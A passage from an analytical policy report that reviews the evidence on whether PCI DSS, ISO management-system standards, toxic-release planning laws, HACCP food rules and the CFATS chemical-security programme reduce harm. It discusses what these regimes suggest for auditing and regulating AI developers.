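| 2016 | 55.4% | 5.8% |
| 2017 | 52.2% | 7.2% |
| 2018 | 36.7% | 7.2% |
| 2019 | 27.9% | 7.7% |
| 2020 | 43.4% | 4.0% |
| 2021 | 38.9% | 5.9% |
| 2022 | 32.4% | 3.2% |
| 2023 | 14.3% | 4.5% |

Some of the figures have changed between publications. In 2016 Verizon put full compliance for 2015 at 37.1%, later revised to 48.4%, and the average share of controls missing that year at 7.4%, later revised to 6.8%. Digital Transactions' *Full PCI Compliance Drops for the First Time in Six Years* reported the original figure for full compliance in 2017 as 52.5%. Only the change from 37.1% to 48.4% is large enough to meaningfully affect estimates of how fast firms improved.

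Nearly all the firms had passed an earlier assessment, and after the interim check they fix what the assessor found, which took 90 days on average in 2015. The 14.3% is therefore the share of firms that had kept everything in place since the last assessment, not the share that ever comply. It also does not directly measure theft. Security Magazine's *Only 1 in 4 global organizations keep cardholder payment data secure* wrongly treated the 2019 compliance figure as a measure of security.

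The sample has also shrunk. When the 2017 figure came out, Verizon was adding about 400 assessment reports a year to its database. The percentages for 2023 are consistent with 9 fully compliant firms out of 63, and those for 2022 with 11 out of 34. If these had been random samples, the true rate could have been from about 8% to 25% in 2023 and from 19% to 49% in 2022. But the samples were not random, and their sources changed. The early figures came from Verizon's own customers, and by 2023 six assessment companies were supplying data. Verizon does not claim that the results are representative, does not know what fraction of the world's assessments they cover, and considers its 2021 data unreliable. The rise to 2016 and the fall to 2019 are probably real for the kind of firm that hires an assessor, but the size of the 2023 drop is much less certain.

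Full compliance is also an odd measure to track, because a single missing document rules it out just as an unguarded database does. Between 2016 and 2023 the share of fully compliant firms fell by about three-quarters, yet the average firm had slightly more of its controls in place at the end than at the start. Verizon suggests that moving to version 4.0 distracted firms in 2023, which would explain many small lapses. The third column of the table is more useful for judging harm, although it also gives every control the same weight.

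### "Not a single" compliant victim

Verizon also investigates card thefts, and its best-known claim about PCI DSS comes from that work. Verizon wrote in 2016 that, of all the payment card breaches its team had examined over 11 years, "not a single organization was fully PCI DSS compliant" when the breach happened. This is weaker evidence that the controls work than it sounds, because only about 9% of the victims between 2010 and 2015 had set up a compliance programme and passed an assessment before the breach. For the other 91%, the claim shows little more than that firms outside the scheme don't meet its requirements.

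For the rest, the trouble is that full compliance is so hard to achieve. Suppose a firm faces 250 independent checks and passes each with probability 0.995. Its chance of passing all of them is

0.995²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.29

Now suppose that PCI DSS does nothing to prevent theft, so thieves are equally likely to hit compliant and non-compliant firms. If investigators were exactly as strict as assessors, they would find 29% of the victims fully compliant, and a run of fifty victims with no compliant firm among them would be next to impossible. But if investigators look harder, so that a firm passes each check with probability 0.98, the chance of a perfect score becomes

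0.98²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.006

Fewer than 1% of victims would then count as compliant. Fifty victims in a row would all be non-compliant about 73% of the time, even if the standard did nothing to prevent breaches.

These numbers illustrate the problem but do not estimate its size. Real failures cluster in badly run firms. If the 4.5% of controls missing in 2023 had been scattered at random, only about one firm in 100,000 would have had a perfect score, but one in seven did. It is also unclear whether investigators look harder than assessors. Verizon says that investigators make a high-level judgement on each of the twelve requirements, in less detail than an assessor, and expects this to make breached firms look more compliant than they were.

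However, an investigator, unlike an assessor, knows that somebody got in, and often how. The old patching rule required firms to protect all their software from known flaws, so a break-in through a known flaw more or less proves that the firm broke the rule. Verizon itself reasons this way, writing that when a "compliant" organisation loses card data, "specific controls must have failed". If a breach counts as proof of a failed control, and a failed control rules out compliance, then no breached firm can count as compliant.

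Some firms have passed an assessment shortly before a theft. Heartland Payment Systems, an American card processor, passed in 2008 and announced in January 2009 that intruders had stolen card data from its network. Visa removed it from the list of compliant companies, and a Visa executive said that investigators had yet to find a victim that was compliant at the time of its breach. In 2013 thieves took the details of 40 million cards from the retailer Target, which Rahaman and colleagues note was certified as compliant. Its chief executive said that Target had been certified that September, about two months before the theft began.

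The assessor and the investigator may both have been right about such a firm, since it could have fallen out of compliance after the assessment. Verizon finds that most organisations do so within three to nine months, and Breat's slides show compliance peaking at each assessment and falling in between. Alternatively, the assessor may have missed something. Either way, banks and customers had only the certificate to rely on. A fair test of the certificate would follow every firm that held one on a given day and keep those that later had a breach in the count.

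Verizon's comparison of victims with other firms is more informative. In 2015, victims' compliance was on average 42 percentage points lower than that of firms at an interim check. The gap was widest for keeping and reading logs, at 86 points, and there was no real gap for encrypting data in transit. One would expect this if logs help firms catch intruders early. But the victims' percentages are all multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests a sample of 16, and the groups were very different. The comparison firms had paid for an assessment, which usually means they were large. In Verizon's breach data, over 40% of card thefts were at organisations with 11 to 100 employees, and small firms tend to have poor logs whether or not they are breached.

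The Ponemon Institute, an American research firm, surveyed 670 security practitioners for its *2011 PCI DSS Compliance Trends Study*. Among those at compliant organisations, 64% reported no breach of card data in the previous two years, against 38% of those at non-compliant ones. Imperva, which sells security products, sponsored the survey. The practitioners reported their own organisations' compliance and breaches, and a firm that has just had a breach is likely to have learned from its investigators that it was not compliant. The 26-point gap could also be a selection effect.

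### Scanners that passed a broken shop

Rahaman and colleagues tested the certification process by building a working online shop with 35 security flaws. A scanner could detect 29 of these from outside, and the Council's rules required a merchant to fix 26 of the 29 to pass. The researchers ordered scans from six companies, four of them on the Council's approved list. After each scan, they fixed only what the company insisted on and ordered another scan, until the shop passed.

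All six companies certified the shop with serious flaws still in it. The best scanner found 21 of the 29 flaws and left 7 in the certified version. Two approved scanners that shared an engine left 18, although one cost $2,995 a year and the other $495. An unapproved service required only three fixes and left 25. No scanner detected that the shop sent customers' login details without encryption.

Some of this reflects how hard it is to test a website from outside. The scanners sent tens of thousands of requests to the shop and still missed flaws in its login pages. But that difficulty doesn't excuse how they handled the flaws they did find. All six detected that the shop's database accepted connections from anywhere on the internet, which should have meant automatic failure, but only two made the researchers fix it. Rahaman and colleagues counted five of the six as breaking the Council's scanning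 rules in this way.

To see whether real shops had similar problems, the researchers ran 17 harmless tests on 1,203 websites that took card payments. They found that 86% of the sites had at least one flaw that should have prevented certification. The most common, on 63% of the sites, was loading code from another company without checking that nobody had altered it. Far fewer had the most alarming faults, such as a database open to the internet (5%). Rahaman and colleagues assume that these sites had passed their scans, since banks require it, so the 86% measures non-compliance that the scheme failed to catch. It does not measure harm, because they did not look at whether any of the sites had lost card data.

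The merchant chooses and pays the scanner. As Rahaman and colleagues point out, a lenient scanner may therefore earn more than a strict one. The Council told the researchers that it warns scanners or removes them from its list after feedback from customers, but a merchant that got an easy pass has little reason to complain. The same incentive would exist if a frontier AI developer could choose its auditor from a list.

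### Fines, banks and a bad comparison

Park and Hastings (2025), in *Weak Enforcement and Low Compliance in PCI DSS*, blame low compliance on weak penalties. The Council publishes no schedule of fines, but industry sources put them at $5,000 to $100,000 a month. For a company the size of Meta, the maximum would be less than 0.001% of annual revenue. The bank that enforces the standard on a merchant also earns money from that merchant and could lose the account by being strict. Park and Hastings want an independent authority to monitor firms and publish their compliance status.

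The complaint about the banks is convincing, but the evidence that stronger enforcement elsewhere produces better compliance is unconvincing. Park and Hastings give PCI DSS a "success rate" of 32%, Verizon's figure for 2022. They compare it with 92% for HIPAA, the American health privacy law; 87% for GDPR, the European Union's data protection law; and 70% for NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive.

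They had no compliance data for HIPAA or GDPR, so they worked backwards from the number of penalties:

success rate = 1 − 10,000 × (penalties ÷ organisations covered)

In 2022, American officials imposed 22 HIPAA penalties in a sector of 2.5 to 3 million organisations, which gives a score of about 92%. But the multiplier of 10,000 is arbitrary. Park and Hastings borrow it from public health, where researchers report rare events per 10,000 people to make the figures easier to read. With a multiplier of 1,000, HIPAA would score 99%. With 100,000, it would score about 20% and GDPR minus 34%.

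The formula would also give a perfect success rate to a regulator that never punished anyone, although it is meant to show that tough enforcement works. The NIS2 figure is a projection that 19 of 27 member states would have written the directive into national law by the end of 2025, so it does not describe firms. The PCI DSS figure is bound to look worst because it is the only one that comes from assessors looking for gaps.

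Park and Hastings may still be right that the fines are too small for large companies. But a bank can also close a shop's account, which would stop it from taking cards and cost most retailers far more than the fines. How often banks do this would be better evidence about enforcement than the size of the fines, but Park and Hastings do not examine it.

### Which controls last

Verizon's breakdown by requirement gives a better idea of what naming a control achieves. In 2023, 90% of firms had everything in place for encrypting card data in transit, and 87% for restricting who could see it. Only 48% had everything in place for security testing, which came last every year from 2014 to 2023. The worst item was the regular vulnerability scan, with a failure rate of 38.5%. Firms also did badly on prompt patching and keeping an inventory of equipment.

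The failed items were specific, such as the requirement for four scans a year. They differ from the successful ones mostly in that someone has to keep repeating the work, whereas encryption tends to stay on once an engineer has set it up. Precise wording lets an assessor see at once that a scan is missing, but it does not make anyone run the scan. Verizon complains that many firms took a "fire and forget" approach, and blames this partly on the lack of any explicit duty to test whether controls still worked. This evidence suggests that a prescriptive list works best for safeguards that stay in place by default, and that the rest also need something like a management system.

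Requiring specific controls can also slow the adoption of better ones. Point-to-point encryption scrambles a card number inside the payment terminal, so a thief who breaks into the shop's network gets nothing usable. Shops that used it could leave some systems out of their assessments, but officially only if the Council had validated the product. In 2016 the Council's list had 24 products but lacked some of the most popular, including ones that banks endorsed. Verizon called this a case of "security leading compliance". The Council's customized approach is meant to address this kind of problem, at least for large firms.

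None of this establishes whether PCI DSS has reduced theft, and neither do total card fraud figures, because the switch to chip cards also affected fraud. Mastercard reported that the cost of counterfeit fraud fell by 54% in a year at American retailers that had moved, or nearly moved, to chip cards. Chips make it harder to turn a stolen number into a fake card, but they don't stop someone stealing the number from a shop's computers, and they push criminals towards online fraud.

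The lax scanners and conflicted banks, by contrast, show failures of enforcement, which would do at least as much damage to a process-based rule. A scanner that detects an open database and still passes it has ignored a plain instruction. An assessor with the same incentives could approve a thin risk assessment even more easily, because the firm sets its own criteria and no test procedure defines failure.

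## Voluntary management-system standards: ISO 9001, 14001, 27001 and 45001

Millions of companies have adopted management-system standards, according to *Do Management System Standards Indicate Superior Performance?*, a study of workplace injuries. The best known come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies. ISO 9001 covers quality, ISO 14001 the environment, ISO 27001 information security and ISO 45001 health and safety at work. Firms mostly adopt them by choice or because a customer insists, as Ford did when it required its suppliers to hold ISO 14001 certificates. Certified workplaces are often safer than others, but researchers disagree about how much of the difference certification causes.

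### The cycle and the certificate

All four standards follow a plan-do-check-act cycle. A firm plans how to control its risks, carries out the plan, checks the results and corrects what went wrong, then begins again. ISO 27001 sets out the cycle in seven chapters of requirements, as *Forecasting the diffusion of ISO/IEC 27001* explains, and lists possible controls in Annex A.

A company seeking certification first has to define the scope of its management system. For Heimdall Power, an Oslo company that monitors power lines, DNV's *Management System Certificate* (2024) lists a scope running from the design of its grid hardware and software to marketing and customer support. At Fingrid, which runs Finland's national grid, the auditors went through all current operations. Other firms certify a single department or data centre, so a customer should read the scope before relying on the certificate.

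The company then assesses its risks. Suppose, using invented figures, that it scores each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for damage, multiplies the two scores, and accepts any risk below 8. An intruder with an engineer's stolen password could send false readings to a grid operator. The company scores this 3 for likelihood and 5 for damage, which makes 15. It decides to require two-factor login, expects the likelihood to fall to 1, and accepts the remaining score of 5. If it had scored the likelihood as 1 at the start, it could have accepted the risk without adding the login requirement.

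The company then goes through Annex A, which lists 93 controls in the current edition, and gives its reasons in the Statement of Applicability for any it leaves out. A company that writes all its own software can exclude the control on outsourced development. A company can also exclude a control because it has rated the matching risk as acceptable, so one that rates its risks leniently can exclude more controls.

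Some months later, an internal auditor, who must not audit their own work, checks whether the engineers log in with two factors. Senior managers regularly review the audit findings, any incidents and changes in the business, and order corrections.

The outside certifier first reads the documents, then interviews staff and samples records to see whether the company does what the documents describe. It returns every year and repeats the full assessment every three years. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publishes ISO 27001 jointly with ISO, notes that certifiers need accreditation from a national body.

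DNV then attested that Heimdall Power's management system conforms to ISO 27001. This does not mean that intruders would fail to get into the company's servers. Certification in health and safety at work has the same limit. Martin Cottam, who chairs ISO's committee on the subject, explains in LRQA's *ISO 45001* (2022), an interview on a certifier's podcast, that certification requires a working management system but no particular level of safety.

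DNV issued the certificate in June 2024 against the 2013 edition of the standard, although ISO and the IEC had replaced that edition in 2022. The certificate was valid until June 2025.

### ISO 14001 and air-pollution rules

Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), tested whether ISO 14001 helps factories obey the law. They compared 3,709 American plants subject to the Clean Air Act, of which 151 were certified by December 2001. For each plant, they measured the share of months in 2000 and 2001 when regulators listed it as out of compliance. Regulators usually list a plant only after a formal warning and several further steps.

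They report that certified plants were out of compliance 11.4% of the time and uncertified plants 12.5%. After adjusting for differences between the two groups, they estimate that certification cut the time out of compliance by 7.7 percentage points, which they put at about 25 days a year (95% interval roughly 4 to 52 days).

Most of this effect comes from the adjustment, which implies that the certified plants would have been out of compliance about 19% of the time without the standard. That would mean the plants that joined were more prone to noncompliance than those that didn't, making ISO 14001 look less effective in an unadjusted comparison. The data partly support this. Plants that had been out of compliance about half the time in 1995–96 were more likely to join than plants with perfect or very poor records, and large or frequently inspected plants were also more likely to join.

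Potoski and Prakash had to infer the rest of the selection effect, partly from each plant's toxic emissions. They assumed that emissions influence whether a plant joins but don't otherwise affect its compliance, because American air rules mostly prescribe equipment and reporting, not quantities. But a plant that emits more probably has more equipment that can fall out of compliance. They say the result holds without the assumption about emissions, but it then depends on a statistical assumption about how unmeasured differences between plants are distributed.

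The raw averages are also suspect. The study's summary table gives an average of 11.4% for all 3,709 plants. Since 96% of the plants had no certificate, the average for uncertified plants must be very close to 11.4%, not 12.5%. The numbers would fit if Potoski and Prakash had accidentally swapped the averages for certified and uncertified plants. Certified plants would then have been out of compliance slightly more often than the rest, and the entire benefit would come from the adjustment.

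They also suggest that the standard helps weak performers most, because the estimated effect drops by 1.2 points, to 6.5, among plants with perfect past records. That drop is much smaller than the main estimate's standard error of 3.4 points, so it is not evidence for or against the claim.

Coglianese and Lazer worry that firms will avoid looking for problems they would then have to fix. Firms might avoid ISO 14001 for a similar reason, because its audits can uncover violations that a regulator may punish. About 25 states protected firms that found and promptly disclosed their own violations, yet plants in those states were not noticeably more likely to adopt the standard. The estimate is imprecise, but fear of self-incrimination does not seem to have been a major obstacle.

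This study measured only compliance, and fewer violations need not mean cleaner air.

### Injuries at certified workplaces

Three studies have compared injuries, a direct measure of harm, at certified and uncertified firms. Levine and Toffel, in *Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010), studied ISO 9001 in a matched sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies. ISO 9001 concerns the quality of products and services, so any effect on injuries would be a by-product.

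Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, studied OHSAS 18001, the forerunner of ISO 45001. They combined the dates of American certifications, which certifiers gave them, with injury records from an annual survey by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which can compel workplaces to answer. LRQA counts just over 1,300 certifications from ten certifiers, but the bureau surveys only a sample of workplaces, and BSI's *Prioritizing people* puts the number of certified workplaces in the analysis at roughly 300. LRQA and BSI both sell certification, so they have an interest in publicising the study.

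Viswanathan and colleagues matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared how injuries changed in each group. Suppose both groups start with 10 cases a year, and the uncertified group falls to 9 while the certified group falls to 7.2. The certified group would have fallen to 9 anyway, so the researchers credit certification only with the 20% drop from 9 to 7.2.

*Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024) used Danish insurance records for 2010–2018 to compare severe accidents at 805 workplaces that adopted a certified system with those at 12,297 matched workplaces that did not.

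| | Before certification (selection effect) | After certification |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 9001, California: Levine and Toffel | Largely removed by matching similar firms | Injury rates slightly lower, total injury costs no lower |
| OHSAS 18001, United States: Viswanathan and colleagues | Fewer injuries than at comparable workplaces | 20% fewer injuries and illnesses |
| OHSAS 18001, Denmark: Dyreborg and colleagues | Severe accidents 14% less likely two years beforehand | No further fall within three years |

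The Californian result is weak support at best. Matching removes differences that researchers can see, such as size and industry, but a firm about to adopt ISO 9001 may also have better managers than its match. It is also odd that injuries became slightly rarer while their total cost did not fall. The remaining injuries may have been more expensive, or the small drop in the rate may be noise.

In both the American and Danish studies, safer workplaces were more likely to adopt the standard. In the American data, each extra injury or illness went with 21% lower odds that a workplace would adopt it within two years, according to LRQA. A site with three more cases than an otherwise similar one would therefore have about half the odds. A buyer who picks certified suppliers will, on average, get safer ones, even if certification does nothing to improve safety. But this may not hold everywhere,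 since Cottam mentions two smaller Spanish studies in which firms seeking certification had worse accident rates than the rest.

The two studies differ on what happens after certification. In Denmark, the risk of a severe accident at adopting workplaces was 0.86 times that at other workplaces two years before certification, and 0.85 times three years after it. A further 20% cut would have lowered the ratio to about 0.69, which is below the later figure's 95% interval (lower bound 0.75). Dyreborg and colleagues found no fall in less serious accidents either.

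Timing could explain part of the disagreement. Preparing for certification takes many months, and a workplace that puts guards on its machines during that time will look safer before it is certified. Dyreborg and colleagues accept that their 14% gap may include such improvements. If it does, some of the apparent selection is an effect of the standard. Accident records from four or five years before certification could help separate selection from the standard's effect.

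The law may matter as well. Danish employers already had a legal duty to assess workplace risks, whereas American federal law has no general duty of that kind, so OHSAS 18001 may have added more to existing practice in the United States than in Denmark. This is speculation, but it would fit the results.

The American estimate may include the effects of other safety changes made around the same time as certification. For example, a company that appoints a determined new safety director may seek certification and replace its dangerous machinery in the same year. Cottam also acknowledges that the study does not show how certification changes the way people work. Even so, a 20% fall in actual injuries, measured against similar workplaces over the same years, is the best evidence that a voluntary management system can reduce harm, though the Danish result is a good reason not to assume that it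 usually does.

Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, followed 211 listed American manufacturers. Safety performance improved after certification, and it improved more in firms with complex and tightly coupled operations, where a fault in one part spreads quickly to others. Coglianese and Lazer's theory would predict something similar, because such firms are hard to regulate with a fixed list of controls. However, a listed company may certify only one factory out of twenty, and company-wide figures cannot show whether the improvement happened at that factory.

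### ISO 27001 and security

ISO 27001 is the fourth most widespread ISO certification, according to Podrecca, whose doctoral thesis is partly about it. Yet nobody seems to have studied security breaches the way Viswanathan and colleagues studied injuries. In the literature review for their Israeli study, Gandal and colleagues cited only two studies on the consequences of ISO 27001 certification, and neither counts breaches.

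Øyvind Toftegaard, a researcher at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), examined how certification relates to the technical security of Norwegian electricity grid operators. According to the summary on his NTNU staff page, *Øyvind Anders Arntzen Toftegaard*, the effect was positive and significant for small operators, inconclusive for medium-sized ones and negative for large ones.

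A small operator may have had no organised approach to security before it sought certification, so the standard gives it a lot to do. A large operator probably has specialists already, and certification could take up their time with paperwork. The negative result could also be due to chance, since Norway has few large grid operators. Toftegaard concluded in his doctoral thesis that regulators should set both managerial and technical requirements, and vary them with the size of the firm and how much the authority knows about security.

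The other study, by Malliouris and Simpson, found that share prices tended to do worse than expected when firms became compliant with ISO 27001. Investors may have thought the certificate cost more than it was worth, or taken it as a hint that the firm had security problems. Because share prices reflect investors' beliefs about a firm's profits, they provide very little evidence about its defences.

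Surveys of certified firms fill some of the gap. Mirtsch and colleagues (2021) asked 125 firms why they used ISO 27001 and what effects they had noticed. But managers who prepared for an audit are not neutral judges of whether the work was worthwhile, and answers from users alone cannot show what would have happened without the standard.

Viswanathan and colleagues could do their study because American employers must report injuries whether or not they hold a certificate, and Dyreborg and colleagues had a national insurance register. Evidence on security is scarce because no comparable public record exists for break-ins. Until there is one, the Israeli survey remains better evidence that organised security work prevents incidents, although it concerned government guidance, not ISO 27001.

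### Certificates that change little

A firm can pass an audit with documents that its staff ignore. In *Corporate Greening Through ISO 14001* (2007), Boiral examined nine Canadian plants with ISO 14001 certificates and concluded that adoption was often ceremonial, a way to satisfy outsiders. Aravind and Christmann (2011) found that certified plants that had put ISO 14001 into practice more thoroughly had better environmental performance than other certified plants. If they are right, researchers who treat all certified plants as alike are combining two quite different groups.

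*Differences in occupational health and safety efforts between adopters and non-adopters* reports, from a survey of 4,202 Danish workplaces, that a small group of the certified ones did a lot of auditing and planning but little to prevent accidents, which could be a sign of decoupling. The workplaces described their own efforts, so decoupling may be more common than the survey suggests.

Decoupling on that scale would reduce a standard's average effect but not eliminate it. If certification cut injuries by 20% on average but a quarter of certified workplaces changed nothing, the other three-quarters would have to cut injuries by an average of about 27%. Knowing which group a supplier belongs to would help buyers a lot, but they can't tell from the certificate because both groups hold the same one.

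Defenders of certification reply that good outside audits prevent this. Potoski and Prakash interviewed three plant managers and nine regulators, who repeatedly told them that external audits discourage firms from shirking. They also contrast ISO 14001 with Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's own management-system programme, which did not require an outside audit at the time and did not appear to reduce its members' pollution.

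The reply is plausible but unproven. The two programmes differ in more than their audits, and the Responsible Care researchers measured pollution, while Potoski and Prakash measured violations. Potoski and Prakash call the role of audits a conjecture. They also list reasons for doubt: ISO 14001 has no apparent way to punish a member that breaks its rules, and a firm can keep its certificate without showing that its compliance has improved. The certified firm also pays the certifier, which creates the same conflict of interest that the PCI DSS scanners had.

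It seems feasible to test the role of audit quality directly, because Viswanathan and colleagues had data from several certifiers, some presumably stricter than others. If audit quality is decisive, injuries should fall most at workplaces whose certifier most often refuses or suspends certificates.

ISO 27001 lets a company set its own criteria for accepting risk, which limits what even strict audits can achieve. Better audits would therefore do more to make firms follow their plans than to strengthen weak ones.

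### ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI

ISO and the IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, the first international management-system standard for AI, in December 2023. It applies to organisations that develop, provide or use AI systems. It follows the same steps as ISO 27001, from setting the scope to management review, and has its own annex of 38 controls.

The main addition is an impact assessment, in which the organisation considers what an AI system could do to individuals, groups and society. For instance, a bank that screens loan applications with a model must consider the applicants it might wrongly refuse as well as its own losses.

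ISO/IEC 42001 does not specify a level of dangerous capability at which a developer must stop or add safeguards, or a test that a model must pass. A frontier developer makes those decisions itself, usually in its frontier safety framework. It could therefore conform with either a cautious or a lax policy on biological weapons, provided it had assessed the risk and documented its reasons.

As with ISO 27001, certifiers assess the management system, not the product. Amazon Web Services announced a certificate covering several named AI services in November 2024, and Anthropic announced one in January 2025. Scope matters even more here than for a maker of grid sensors, because a certificate for services that customers can buy may not cover a more capable model that the developer uses only internally. Theft or loss of control of that model could do just as much damage.

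No study seems to have linked ISO/IEC 42001 to reduced harm, and one is unlikely to do so soon. Viswanathan and colleagues' 2024 study used records from 1995 to 2016. A similar study of AI would need certification dates and a register of incidents that both certified and uncertified organisations had to report. Researchers could then test, for example, whether certified banks wrongly refuse fewer loans than uncertified ones, but they could not use this method to study catastrophes that have never happened.

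## When the law requires a risk plan: toxic chemicals, food and chemical plants

Careful firms are more likely than careless ones to seek an ISO certificate, so it is hard to tell what the certificate adds. A law that makes every firm of a certain kind write a risk plan avoids much of this problem, because careless firms have to plan too. American laws like this cover toxic pollution and food, and one covered the security of chemical plants until 2023. There is reasonable evidence that these laws reduced pollution and illness, but almost none on whether they made chemical plants safer from attack.

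### Planning laws in 14 states

In the 1990s, 14 American states adopted laws that required factories to plan how to pollute less. According to Speir's 2007 book review, *Leveraging the Private Sector*, a plant had to track its use of certain toxic chemicals and identify alternatives that would reduce their use and release. The laws did not specify equipment or limit emissions.

Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, studied just over 31,000 factories, some subject to these planning laws and some not. American manufacturers must report their toxic releases each year to a public register, the Toxics Release Inventory. Bennear found that total pounds released fell more at plants subject to a planning law. Those plants were also more likely to cut pollution at source, for example by changing a process so that it produces less waste.

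The comparison with other states is essential because releases were falling everywhere. They fell by 46% nationally in 11 years, a drop usually attributed in part to the register, which let neighbours and newspapers see who was polluting. Only any extra fall in a state with a planning law can be attributed to that law.

Firms could not opt out of these laws, but states could choose whether to pass them, so a selection effect is still possible. Speir recounts that in an early comparison, releases seemed to be falling much faster in the states with planning laws. A closer look showed that those states already had lower releases before the laws took effect.

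Bennear dealt with that difference in 2007 by following the same plants over time. Suppose the average plant in a planning state goes from 80,000 pounds a year to 60,000, while the average plant elsewhere goes from 100,000 to 90,000. Comparing only the later figures would credit the law with a 30,000-pound reduction, although 20,000 pounds of that gap existed at the start. Comparing the changes gives 10,000. But a state that passes a planning law may also hire more pollution inspectors in the same years, and its plants would then clean up faster with or without the plans.

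Planning probably leads plants to make cheap improvements but not expensive ones. In a survey that Speir describes, Andrews, Hutson and Edwards asked managers how their plants' environmental performance had changed over three years. The improvements were in areas that on-site staff control, such as energy use, recycling, leaks and spills. Large cuts in air and water pollution usually need new equipment, which head office has to pay for. The survey recorded only managers' impressions, but Robert Kagan's study of 14 pulp mills supports the same conclusion. The mills' largest gains over time came when governments tightened pollution limits. The best-run mills were much cleaner than the worst, but even their managers rarely went far beyond competitors, because of the cost.

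### Pounds released and harm done

Releases are a closer measure of harm than the certificates and audit scores that most studies of standards rely on, but they are imperfect because a pound of one chemical can be far more poisonous than a pound of another. If a plant replaces 1,000 pounds of a solvent with 100 pounds of one that is 50 times as toxic, its releases fall by 90% while the danger rises fivefold. A planning law that requires firms to look for substitutes could encourage swaps like this, and they would count as successes if releases were measured only in pounds. The harm also depends on where the chemical goes, since fumes that drift over a school do more damage than the same quantity in a sealed landfill.

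The plants also supply their own figures. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a working paper on pollution-prevention plans, points out that closer monitoring can push reported releases up or down, depending on whether regulators can verify them. A plant that expects an inspector to check its figures has a reason to correct an earlier underestimate, so its reported pollution may rise while its actual pollution stays the same. If nobody can check, a plant under pressure to improve can report less than it releases. Planning could also raise reported releases, because a firm that starts tracking its chemicals may discover releases it had never counted, and that would make the laws look less effective than they were.

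Coglianese and Crum argue for process-based AI rules and cite Bennear's study as evidence that planning laws reduced toxic air pollution. Bennear's main measure was total pounds released, and the study does not show how much people's health improved.

### How HACCP works

Food regulators have better data on harm because health departments count people who get sick. Their main process-based requirement is hazard analysis and critical control points, or HACCP. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) requires it for meat and poultry, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires it for seafood and juice.

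A company that presses apple juice, for example, first lists what could make a customer ill, such as *E. coli* from apples that fell on soiled ground, a toxin from mouldy fruit, or broken glass from the bottling line. It then looks for the critical control points, the steps where it can remove a hazard or reduce it to a safe level. For *E. coli*, that step is pasteurisation. Washing the apples helps, but it doesn't reliably kill the bacteria.

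Next, the company sets a critical limit for the step, in this example 72°C for 15 seconds. A thermometer records the temperature continuously. If the temperature drops to 70°C, a valve sends the juice back for reheating, and a supervisor holds any bottles that got past the valve. Somebody regularly checks the thermometer against a more accurate one, and the company keeps the temperature charts so that an inspector can read them.

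HACCP is process-based, but the company still ends up writing a rule for its own equipment that is as exact as anything in PCI DSS. That part of the plan is easy to inspect, because anyone can see whether the temperature chart dipped below 72°C. The hazard analysis is much harder to judge, because an inspector has to think of hazards the company left out.

### Illness after the juice and meat rules

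Minor and Parrett (2017), in *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Final Juice HACCP*, estimated that the juice rule prevented between 462 and 508 illnesses a year and that its benefits compared favourably with its cost. They used illness and outbreak data from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention for 1998–2008, which span the rule's introduction in the early 2000s. They compared the change in illnesses linked to juice with the change in illnesses that the rule could not have affected.

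This is the most direct evidence that a compulsory planning rule reduced harm, because every juice processor it covered had to comply and the outcome measured was illness. The main reason for caution is that outbreaks are irregular. If one bad batch made 400 people ill in a year before the rule, it would add 100 a year to a four-year average, and the absence of a similar batch after the rule would look like progress.

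The juice rule required processors to have a plan and also to use a treatment that cuts the most resistant germ of concern by a factor of 100,000. A company with a careful hazard analysis would still break the rule if its treatment fell short of that reduction. Minor and Parrett's estimate therefore covers planning and an outcome-based requirement together.

The same difficulty affects the meat and poultry rule, after which Salmonella and foodborne illness both fell. An assessment by the USDA Economic Research Service lists testing for Salmonella, testing for *E. coli* and written sanitation procedures alongside the HACCP plans. The department also set Salmonella performance standards that plants had to meet. Any of these could have produced the improvement, so a regulator who required only the plans could not count on the same result.

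The Mercatus Center's *Federal Regulation of Food Safety* is much more critical and counts the earlier HACCP rules as failures. Mercatus is a think tank that is generally sceptical of regulation. The USDA expected its rule to cost industry $2.2 billion over 20 years and admitted that it could not predict how much illness the rule would prevent. It estimated that a 14 to 17% fall in illness would cover the cost. Mercatus cites a study from four years later that found the costs could "plausibly exceed" the benefits.

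That argument is about value for money, since a rule can prevent illness and still cost too much. It does not contradict Minor and Parrett, who looked at a different food and found that the benefits held up. But the USDA's admission shows that the department required thousands of plants to plan without knowing whether the plans would work. It also combined the planning with so much else that the effect of the plans was hard to measure afterwards.

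### Chemical plants and the plan that government approves

The most demanding of these laws was the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), introduced in 2007. Congress worried that attackers could release a toxic gas such as chlorine near people's homes, or steal ingredients for a bomb. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ran the programme, later through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

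*Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2020), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes how the programme worked. A site that held more than a set amount of any of about 300 chemicals had to complete an online survey within 60 days. If DHS judged the site high-risk, it placed the site in one of four tiers. The site then had 120 days to submit an assessment of its weak points and a security plan.

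The plan had to meet 18 standards, most of which described a result. The cybersecurity standard, for instance, required a site to "deter cyber sabotage", including by keeping intruders out of the computers that run its equipment, but the site chose how. DHS analysts read the plan, and inspectors visited to see whether it described the site accurately and was good enough. High-risk sites then had to implement the approved plan (Congressional Research Service, 2023), and inspectors generally returned 12 to 18 months after approval to check that they had.

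Approval therefore turned 18 broad results into a list of named controls for one site. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2018) describes a company that committed in its site plan to a chain-link fence and an alarm on the gate of the cage that held its chemicals. Inspectors found neither. They could check the site against its plan without having to judge whether it was secure in general. This answers the common complaint that process-based requirements are too vague to enforce.

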